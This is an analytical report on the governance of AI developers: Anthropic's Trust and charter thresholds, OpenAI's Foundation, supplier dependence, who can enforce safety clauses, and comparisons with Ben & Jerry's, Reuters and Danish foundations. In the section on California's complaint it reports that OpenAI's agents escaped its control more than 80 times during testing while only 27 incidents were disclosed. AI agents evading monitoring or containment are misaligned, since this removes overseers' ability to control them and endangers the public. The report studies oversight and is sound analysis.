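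A contract under section 122(18) cannot override the charter, so a drafter can add a charter clause that forbids any agreement limiting the safety body's powers. The charter could also require the company to publish its agreements with large stockholders.

### Leaving seats empty

Inaction can weaken a provision without any vote. Anthropic's Trust lost its board majority for months in 2026 because it did not replace a director who had resigned.

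By default, section 223 of Delaware's code lets the remaining directors elected by a class fill that class's empty seats. A charter can also set a deadline after which a named outsider makes the appointment. Delaware allows directors to have unequal votes, so a charter can also give an empty seat's vote to the remaining directors of that class. If Anthropic's charter had included this voting provision, the Trust's three directors would have had four votes between them over the summer.

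Whether a safety committee must approve releases or can only halt them also matters more when seats are empty. If the committee has too few members to meet, a release that needs its approval is held up, but a release that doesn't need approval can go ahead because the committee cannot vote to halt it.

### How hard is it to change Anthropic's Trust?

Published accounts of how these provisions can be amended or removed seem to contradict each other, mainly because some describe the charter, which creates the Trust's special share, and others describe the trust agreement, which governs the trustees who hold that share.

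Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the Trust's arrangements. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The charter had its own thresholds, which AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted in 2024. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways:

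| Way to reach the threshold | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred |
| One vote by all voting stock, leaving out the Trust's shares | 75% | 85% |

The stricter thresholds took effect a year after the Trust's powers had fully phased in. AI Lab Watch dated the change to November 2025, but it could have been as late as July 2026, depending on when the board recorded that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Either way, they were in force before the company prepared its charter for the listing, unless an earlier amendment had changed them.

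Amending the Trust's provisions also required the votes of 75% of the board, which meant four of five directors, or six of seven if the rule stayed the same when the board grew. Any two of the Trust's four directors could then have blocked an amendment.

The charter of September 2026, as loops found, had no stockholder override, and converting the Trust's share required both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. This fits section 242, which would give the Trust a separate vote on any amendment that harmed its share. The charter's supermajorities therefore added to the Trust's protection. If stockholders could act without the trustees, as Morley and colleagues explained, they had to do so through the trust agreement.

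Before the listing, the formula counted preferred stock, which is not among the five classes in the prospectus. The founders now have a majority of the general vote.

To see what the founders' votes could do, suppose that 85% of the general vote were enough to rewrite the trust agreement, and that there are 10 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own 1.68 billion:

- The founders' special share adds 10.04 billion votes, for a total of 20.04 billion.
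- 85% of that total is 17.03 billion votes.
- The founders have 11.72 billion votes, counting their special share and their own Class A stock.
- They need another 5.31 billion of the 8.32 billion votes that other people hold, or 64%.

The founders could not remove the Trust alone, but they could do it with about two-thirds of the other stockholders' votes. This is harder because many small investors never vote. If holders of only 80% of the outside shares voted, the founders would need 80% of those votes. But investors who disliked costly safety delays might vote with the founders. The other stockholders could not remove the Trust without the founders, because together they have only 41.5% of the votes.

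The 85% threshold therefore protects less than it seems to. Before the listing, a fund with more than 15% of the voting stock could have blocked such a vote by itself. In this example, a fund would need 36% of the outside shares to do so. Leaving the founders' special share out of the count, as the old charter left out the Trust's shares, would be safer.

Employees add little to the founders' power to amend, because their votes mainly concern the designated board seat.

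### Depending on suppliers who are also investors

Even a provision that nobody can amend may have little effect if the company can't afford to act on it. According to Zinner, Anthropic had roughly $900 billion in commitments after the listing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

Mowshowitz counted $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before the listing, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these sums are more than three times the first year's commitments but less than a third of the full amount. Anthropic could survive a delay of a few months, but it needs enormous revenue growth over the longer term, regardless of who sits on its board.

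Anthropic's contracts with Broadcom, a chip company, show that a supplier can also be a lessor, a lender and a stockholder. Under an agreement that Rijo found among the listing exhibits, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of the rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for equipment. The notes normally bear 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add about $430 million in interest in the first year. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026.

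Other suppliers have tied their funding to milestones. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Google's funding partly depends on revenue, but the revenue targets are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't work out how much a six-month delay would cost.

The listing made Anthropic somewhat less dependent on these conditions. Google and AMD immediately bought $12.5 billion of stock, which replaced the same amount of future conditional funding. Google still had $10 billion to provide under its conditions, and AMD up to $2.5 billion.

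There are also limits on how much of the company a supplier can own, though they are hard to interpret. Rijo reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, but Zinner's figures from the final prospectus put that stake at 14.6%. The cap may apply only to some kinds of stock or exclude certain conversions.

A supplier could influence a release without threatening anyone, because the directors already know the payment dates. A company could ease this pressure by negotiating a "safety pause" into its supply contracts. If its safety body held back a model, milestones would move back by the length of the delay, and the delay would not count as a breach. Suppliers would charge for such a term and would want to limit how long a pause could last.

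### Would OpenAI's provisions survive a listing?

OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company was preparing for an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and that it might file in the second half of 2026.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's Class N rights. Stock exchanges accept companies whose public stockholders have little or no say. Snap, for example, sold non-voting shares to the public in 2017. The Foundation would keep appointing every director unless it agreed to a change.

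Companies usually adopt a new charter when they list, and bankers may argue that the shares would sell for more if investors could elect some of the company's directors. The Foundation would have to approve any such change and give California notice. The risk is that it might agree, because a higher share price would make it richer and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

New shares would also slightly weaken the Foundation's protection against investors who wanted to remove its directors. If OpenAI issued new stock equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%. Assuming votes are proportional to ownership, the other stockholders would then need 87% of their own votes to dismiss a director against the Foundation's wishes, down from 90%.

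A stock market listing could strengthen OpenAI's provisions in one respect, by requiring it to publish the contract that gives its safety committee a right of approval. Companies generally have to publish their material contracts when they go public, which is how Anthropic's trust agreement was disclosed. OpenAI could still ask to redact parts that were confidential and not material.

### What should be hard to change?

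The case for making safety provisions hard to change is that companies will most want to drop them when they are most needed. A board that promises to put safety first while the company has few customers may reconsider when a delay would cost $10 billion.

The people who write these provisions can make mistakes, which is why Anthropic wanted stockholders to be able to override its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees choose their own successors, so if they became careless, or came to care more about their positions than about the mission, nobody else could easily replace them. Permanent rules can also become outdated. A charter written in 2021 that required a particular safety test before every release might now force the company to run a useless test while it neglected better ones.

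A sensible compromise is to entrench the company's purpose and the independence of the people who enforce it, and to put technical standards in documents that are easier to revise. A charter could also require two votes, held a year apart, before the company weakens a safety power. The delay would still let the company correct a mistake but would prevent it from abandoning a commitment during a crisis.

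Some changes strengthen a provision in one way and weaken it in another. These would be hard to handle under the one-way rule that some lawyers might prefer. That rule would let a simple majority strengthen a provision but require a supermajority to weaken it. Anthropic's employee check, for example, lets staff resist a bad choice by the Trust, but it also lets them protect a director whom the Trust has good reason to remove. Under a one-way rule, someone would have to decide which effect was more important before anyone knew how many votes the change required.

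## Who can enforce a safety clause?

Enforcing a safety clause requires someone with both the right to sue over it and a reason to. Stockholders, holders of special shares and state officials sometimes have that right. The people the clause is supposed to protect almost never have it, so they have to rely on laws that apply to any company.

| Enforcer | Can sue over | Must prove | Can win |
|---|---|---|---|
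| Stockholders | Failure to balance interests, or a breach of the charter | That no sensible person could have approved the decision, or that it broke a specific term | Usually a court order, rarely damages |
| Holder of a special share | Interference with its votes or vetoes | That the charter gives it the right and the company ignored it | An order seating its directors or voiding the company's action |
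| State attorney general | Misuse of a charity, or deception of or danger to the public | A breach of the charity's purpose, or of a consumer or nuisance law | Removal of a charity's directors, court orders, penalties |
| Party to a contract | Breach of that contract | The promise and the breach, plus a loss if it wants damages | Damages, or an order to keep the promise |
| Donor to a charity | Misuse of the gift | That the gift had a specific purpose and the charity departed from it | An order enforcing the purpose, and perhaps repayment |
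| Member of the public | Personal injury or loss, but not the charter | That the company's unlawful conduct caused it | Damages or a court order |

### Stockholders

Section 367 of Delaware's public benefit corporation law limits who can sue over directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Stockholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so the dollar threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

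Because Anthropic is listed, owning $2 million of its stock is enough to sue under Section 367. That is about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83, or roughly 0.0001% of the company. Otherwise the threshold would be 2%, which is $35 billion at a value of about $1.75 trillion, and very few investors could afford that. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so owners of non-voting stock can sue too.

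OpenAI Group is unlisted, so the 2% rule applies to it. When the restructuring closed, the value of the Foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so the threshold was about $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, but a group of worried employees would struggle to reach it.

Winning such a suit is much harder than bringing one, because the statute protects almost any decision by an informed, disinterested board. The claim also usually belongs to the company, so a stockholder must ask the board to sue or show that at least half the directors (four of the seven on Anthropic's full board) could not consider the request fairly. The stockholder must normally have owned stock when the board made the decision, so people who first bought at the listing cannot challenge Anthropic's earlier choices this way.

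Getting evidence is another obstacle. Delaware lets stockholders inspect company records before they sue, but since 2025 it has mostly limited them to formal records, such as board minutes. In a case like OpenAI's, where the early warnings seem not to have reached the board, the minutes might contain nothing useful.

People who bring these cases, and their lawyers, also stand to earn little from them. Any damages for harm to the company go to the company, and a charter can shield directors from paying. A court may still award fees to lawyers who win a useful change in how the company is run, but other work offers them a more reliable income.

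Investors who think a company spends too much on safety can also use section 367. A fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could claim that a six-month delay neglected stockholders' returns. The directors would probably win, for the same reasons they would beat a stockholder who wanted more caution.

Section 367 covers only the duty to balance, so a stockholder could argue that its minimum holding does not apply to a suit over OpenAI Group's mission-only clause, which forbids balancing on safety issues. No court is known to have ruled on this.

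Stockholders in a listed company can also sue under federal securities law if the company misled them about its safety practices and they lost money when the truth came out. They need no minimum stake and can win damages, so lawyers are more eager to take these cases. But such a suit only compensates investors for a fall in the share price and does not make the company carry out the safety measures it described.

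### Holders of special shares

A holder of special shares has the easiest case to prove. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected, the Trust could sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery under section 225 of the state's corporate code, a fast procedure for deciding who holds a board seat. If OpenAI Group rewrote its mission without the OpenAI Foundation's consent, the Foundation could ask the court to declare the change void. In both cases, the judge would only have to read the charter and check what the company did, without deciding whether a model was safe.

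The Trust would have more trouble suing over a safety decision. It owns one share, which has no market price and no claim on profits, so it probably cannot meet the threshold in section 367. It would have to replace directors instead. The Foundation easily meets the threshold with its 26% stake, but it can replace directors more quickly than it can sue them.

These rights depend on the holder wanting to use them. Foundation directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board would be suing over decisions they had helped to make.

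### Attorneys general and the parties to a contract

State attorneys general can act when a charity's directors will not. California has the authority to make sure the OpenAI Foundation follows its articles of incorporation, as stated in the MOU between the California Attorney General and OpenAI.

In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that under California law only a director, a sufficient number of members or the Attorney General can sue to remove a charity's director. The Attorney General would have to prove that the charity's directors abandoned its purpose, misused its assets or breached their duties. California gives its Attorney General ten years to sue over a charitable trust, much longer than most private plaintiffs get. The remedies are strong. In a 2018 case that OpenAI cited, a court removed the directors of the charity Wounded Warriors Support Group and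 put a receiver in charge.

Charity law applies to OpenAI Group only through the Foundation, and it does not apply to Anthropic, because Anthropic is a business. Delaware's public benefit statute gives the state's Attorney General no role in enforcing the balance between profit and public benefit.

The MOU also gives California a contract to enforce, but the only parties to it are the Attorney General and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI Group failed to publish its annual report, the state would sue the Foundation for not making the company comply. The MOU sets no penalties, so the likely result would be a court order requiring the Foundation to keep its promise.

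California might be able to take the more drastic step of challenging OpenAI's 2025 restructuring itself. The Attorney General agreed not to object to it on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. If an important statement turned out to be false, he could argue that he was free to object. A judge would hesitate to undo a completed restructuring that investors had relied on, but the threat would give the state bargaining power.

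OpenAI's other safety contracts are harder to enforce because the state is not a party to them. If the company ignored the Safety and Security Committee's right of approval, the Foundation would have to sue, either on its own initiative or under pressure from the state.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He sued in federal court in August 2024, after dropping a similar suit in California state court. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his money for a charitable purpose and then become a closed, profit-making business. His 26 original claims included fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of a charitable trust.

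Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the three claims that Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because a former director has no right to sue for it, but she let him sue as a donor. She explained her reasons in the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

Until 1964, only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" to sue too, partly because one official could not realistically police every charity. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a UCLA professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had funded. The court also relied on a leading summary of American trust law, under which the person who creates a charitable trust may enforce it.

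Musk had given much of his money through donor-advised funds, which legally owned it before they passed it on. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that this did not take away his right to sue.

Musk had the right to sue because he had made gifts, not because he was a founder. The ruling therefore would not help a founder or investor enforce Anthropic's purpose, since buying stock is not a charitable gift.

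Musk also had to prove that his gifts created a trust with a specific purpose. In March 2025 the judge called that question "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She added that if a trust existed and OpenAI was breaching it, fairness would favor an injunction.

By January 2026 she thought there was enough evidence for a trial. Some of it came from the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

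Musk said he had made his gifts on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Neither condition is about safety, and being open source can conflict with it, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose workings are public. The founders had agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but even if Musk had won completely, the case might not have established what that required.

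In January 2026 Musk asked for more than $100 billion for himself from the OpenAI nonprofit, whose mission he said he was defending. Three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising.

OpenAI objected that Musk was trying to revive claims he had no right to bring on the nonprofit's behalf. It also argued that having a judge police its business decisions indefinitely would be unworkable and would displace the attorneys general, who had spent over a year reviewing the restructuring. The workability argument applies to any suit that asks a court to oversee an AI developer's releases, even one brought by a plaintiff with better standing than Musk.

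On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors unanimously found that both remaining claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. The judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

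The time limit was three years, so Musk's claims had to have arisen in about August 2021 or later. According to Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

A mission is hard to enforce against a company that moves away from it gradually. A judge may find no clear breach if someone sues at the first sign of change, but by the time the breach is obvious, it may be too late.

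Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His chances do not look good. According to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get only another chance to argue about the mission.

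California Attorney General Rob Bonta stayed out of the case and negotiated the MOU instead. Musk had named him in the suit, and in February 2025 Bonta asked the court to dismiss him, citing the states' constitutional protection from suits in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that his office also refused to join Musk's side and declined that June to reconsider.

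### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's wider safety practices. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute but no charity law, and the introduction doesn't mention the MOU or the mission-only clause. Press accounts describe the same two legal grounds. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other laws, so charity law could still enter the case.

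To win under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring but broke its own policies. For the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares. Local governments in California have used nuisance claims to make lead-paint companies pay to clean up homes.

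Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking orders to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The penalty depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts sometimes count each misled person as a violation instead. With 10 million misled users, the maximum would be $25 billion per defendant, though a judge could set a much lower figure. Anything the Foundation paid would come from the charitable assets that the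 Attorney General is supposed to protect.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

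Bonta's office disputes OpenAI's account of its cooperation, accusing the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The MOU provides for quarterly meetings and timely information, but the state still had to use its ordinary investigative powers to seek details of a serious incident, and it says it did not get enough.

Bonta negotiated OpenAI's safety provisions, but he based his suit on laws that would apply equally to a developer without such provisions. These laws suit the case better because they apply to the company directly, do not depend on directors' motives, and allow financial penalties, which the MOU does not. The MOU expressly preserves both sides' rights in other cases, so the state could still sue later over a breach of the MOU.

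Because the state is treating broken promises as deception, other developers might respond to the suit by promising less. A company that had never described its monitoring would be harder to accuse of lying about it, though the state could still bring the nuisance claim.

### Members of the public

The public cannot enforce a PBC's purpose, so anyone harmed by an AI system would have to rely on ordinary laws on negligence, product safety or computer crime.

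People can also ask an attorney general to act. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* describes how a coalition urged Attorney General Bonta to stop OpenAI's investors from gaining more than $300 billion in nonprofit assets. Attorneys general do not have to respond, and they have limited staff and many other cases.

Attorneys general who do not supervise OpenAI's nonprofit can sue the company under consumer law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of hiding ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users, according to Boone.

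Private groups are trying a similar approach. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the request.

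Unlike the state, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert its own resources to deal with the problem. Even if it wins, it cannot collect civil penalties.

### Who can hold Anthropic's trustees to their duty?

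Someone may also need to enforce the duties of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of the company's board. An attorney general usually enforces such duties when a trust is charitable. But a court would probably not treat this Trust as a charity, because the balance it exists to protect includes stockholders' returns.

Purpose trust law generally lets the founding document name who can enforce the trust, in this case the company and certain long-standing stockholders. To win, they would have to show that the trustees had breached the agreement or their duties. A court could then order the trustees to comply or, in a serious case, remove them.

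These enforcers have more reason to sue trustees who are too strict than trustees who are too lax. Suppose the trustees replaced a director because he had voted to release a dangerous but lucrative model. Management or angry investors might claim that the trustees had failed to weigh stockholders' interests. By contrast, management had little reason to complain when the Trust left a board seat empty for months in 2026, because the Trust lost its board majority as a result.

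Safety-minded employees or investors who together held enough stock could sue if the trustees were lax. The suit would be hard to win because trustees have wide discretion over whom to appoint and when. The trustees' yearly vote on whether to keep each colleague is a more practical check.

### Proposals to widen enforcement

The most developed proposal would give donors standing to enforce the terms of their gifts. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that donors often lack this standing, and the group has introduced a model bill in several states that would provide it.

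This would make it easier to sue a charity like the OpenAI Foundation, but not a business like Anthropic. Donors may also have their own motives. Musk ran a competing AI company while asking a court to supervise OpenAI's product releases. Such a suit can consume a charity's money and its directors' time even if the charity wins. For that reason, California's Supreme Court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" when it widened the right to sue in 1964.

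As a compromise, California lets its Attorney General authorize a private person to sue a charity in the state's name. The private party conducts the lawsuit, and the state can refuse permission to a competitor or someone with a baseless complaint. But this does not help when the Attorney General is reluctant to act.

For PBCs, Delaware could copy the model law on which many other states based their benefit corporation laws. That law lets a company's articles name additional people who may sue if the company fails to pursue its public benefit, though they cannot win damages. A developer could name a university, a safety research group or an association of its own employees. Delaware has no equivalent, but a company there could sign a contract with such a group or issue it a special share.

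The company would have to choose an enforcer that was neither too friendly nor too hostile. A watchdog that depended on the company for access or funding might never sue. One that opposed advanced AI altogether might challenge every release, and the founders would be unlikely to name it.

Legislators could let anyone sue over a breach of a safety clause. The public would then no longer depend on a stockholder or an official to sue, but competitors could sue to delay each other's models. Judges would also have to rule quickly on technical risks that experts disagree about, and courts might reach different decisions about the same model.

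These objections are weaker for duties that a judge can check without deciding whether a model is safe. For example, a watchdog could have the right to see the committee's approval for each release and to ask a court to stop any release that lacked one. The company could meet the approval requirement with a careless review, so the watchdog would also need the right to see the reasons for each approval. Developers would resist disclosing reasons that revealed security flaws or trade secrets, unless the watchdog agreed to keep them confidential.

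## What have similar provisions achieved in other industries?

Companies outside AI have used independent boards, special shares and stated missions for decades, and bidders, parent companies and governments have tested several of these provisions. Provisions that gave someone voting rights have usually lasted better than promises to respect a mission. But the holders sometimes used those rights for commercial reasons, or waived them when the company needed money.

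### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, in 2000. Just Food put the price at $326 million. The merger agreement is public because Cohen (2022), in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, filed it with a New York court. It gave the subsidiary its own board of 11:

| Seats | Who chooses the directors |
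|---|---|
| 7 | The independent directors already in those seats |
| 2 | At first Meadowbrook Lane, an investment firm, then the directors in those seats |
| 1 | Unilever |
| 1 (the chief executive) | Unilever, after consulting members of the board |

Unilever promised to elect each group's candidates. It could remove an independent director only if most of that director's own group asked it to.

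The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission. It could also block new products, marketing materials and uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever controlled finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not give to the board, and it had final approval of the annual business plan. Many decisions could fall under both the board's authority and Unilever's, and the agreement had no procedure for settling which applied.

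The right to sue was narrower than the public was told at the time. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, to protect the social mission. But the agreement let those two enforce only certain terms, such as those on layoffs, wages and a fund for socially minded suppliers. Directors could also sue over their own appointment and removal. Nobody outside the two companies could enforce the clause on the social mission.

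The arrangement worked for about twenty years. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont. The board objected that this would violate the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*).

The serious test came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states' pension funds began selling their Unilever shares in response. In June 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to another company, which could continue the sales. The independent board voted five to two to sue. A judge refused to block the sale, finding the alleged harm too speculative, and the two sides settled. Unilever had treated the matter as operational, and the business changed hands before that could be fully argued in court.

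The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements on the war in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had pushed out a chief executive for supporting the social mission. Unilever denied censorship and said he had resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired Ben & Jerry's independent board, lost her post the same month. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), Magnum accuses her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

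The money for the social mission proved easy to cut off. The agreement guaranteed annual contributions for ten years, starting at $1.1 million and rising with prices and sales. After that, they would continue only while the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work remained "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the foundation lost its funding in 2025 and had to leave its office in July 2026. The foundation plans to suspend operations at the end of the year unless a court rules in its favor. Magnum blames the trustees, citing an audit that found grants to organizations in which some of them held senior positions. The trustees say the audit was a pretext and that Magnum never disclosed it.

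On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims brought by Ben & Jerry's board and part of an eighth. The judge read the agreement as giving neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors can still challenge new rules on who can serve, and can sue on their own behalf over missed payments.

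Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen thinks the company appointed the directors improperly, while its spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. The lawsuit was ongoing in December. Magnum reported that the brand's sales had grown 9% so far in 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026), so the dispute has put little visible financial pressure on the owner.

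Before the spin-off, van den Hoek concluded that the board's seats had been "surprisingly resilient", far more so than Unilever's contractual promises. Later events make the seats look weaker. An owner that promises not to remove directors may still be able to change who qualifies as one. A charter can prevent this by requiring the special directors' consent to any new qualification.

### The Reuters Founders Share

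The owners of Reuters, the news agency, set up a trust in 1941 to protect its independence. When the company listed in 1984, the trustees received a single "Founders Share", and nobody else was allowed to hold 15% or more of the stock. If anyone obtained or sought control, which the company's rules defined as 30% of the votes, the Founders Share would carry enough votes for the trustees to pass or defeat any resolution. At all other times it had little effect, unlike the share that gives Anthropic's founders a permanent majority of the general vote.

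In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, offered about £8.7 billion for Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own roughly 53% of the combined business. The trust's first principle was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, so the trustees had both a clear reason and enough votes to stop the deal.

The trustees of the Reuters Founders Share Company allowed Thomson to take over Reuters. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the Reuters Trust Principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive alone. In exchange, the combined company adopted the principles and issued a new Founders Share, and Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, promised to use its votes to support them.

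The limit on ownership therefore failed in its biggest test, even though the trustees clearly had the power to enforce it. But they used their power to refuse as leverage to protect editorial independence under the new owner. Their reasoning resembles that of OpenAI's directors in 2023, who could also argue that giving way served the mission better than letting the company collapse. A safety body with an absolute veto may face the same choice if its developer runs short of money and the only rescuer is less careful about safety.

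### Companies controlled by foundations

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Typically, a founder gave the foundation a controlling stake and instructed it to keep the company going and spend the dividends on research or charity.

Shares with extra votes let a foundation keep control without owning most of the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of the company's A shares through a holding company. They make up about 24% of the stock and carry ten times as many votes as the B shares, so their portion of the vote is:

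(24 × 10) / (24 × 10 + 76) ≈ 76%

Economists have studied companies controlled by foundations because standard theory predicts that they will do badly. A foundation has no owners to complain about low profits, and a hostile bidder cannot buy it out. Thomsen and Rose (2004) tested this prediction on companies listed in Copenhagen and found that those controlled by foundations performed about as well as the rest in stock returns, accounting profits and market value.

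*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on a combined index of long-term financial, investment and employment behavior. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite an estimate from the same line of research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of others.

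These comparisons probably overstate the effect of foundation ownership, because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful. Controlling for size and industry cannot fully correct for this.

The owners' stability also explains the results more simply than their charitable mission does. An owner that never sells can wait for returns, whether or not it has a charitable purpose. Many foundations also have charter instructions to preserve the company, so the companies' longer survival partly reflects those instructions. To isolate the effect of a mission, researchers would have to compare foundations with equally stable owners that had no charitable purpose. None of these studies measured whether the companies caused less harm to outsiders, which is the question that matters for AI safety.

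Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that they performed better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management. Directors who are less involved in running a company may find it easier to judge it. The study measured financial performance and cannot prove that distance was the cause, but it weakens OpenAI's case for having nearly the same directors on the boards of its foundation and its company.

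Foundations do use their power. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly. The company's chair and six other independent directors disagreed and left. They could not stop the foundation because it held most of the votes. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. But the foundation intervened to make the company more competitive, and sharing a chair reduced the distance between the two that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable.

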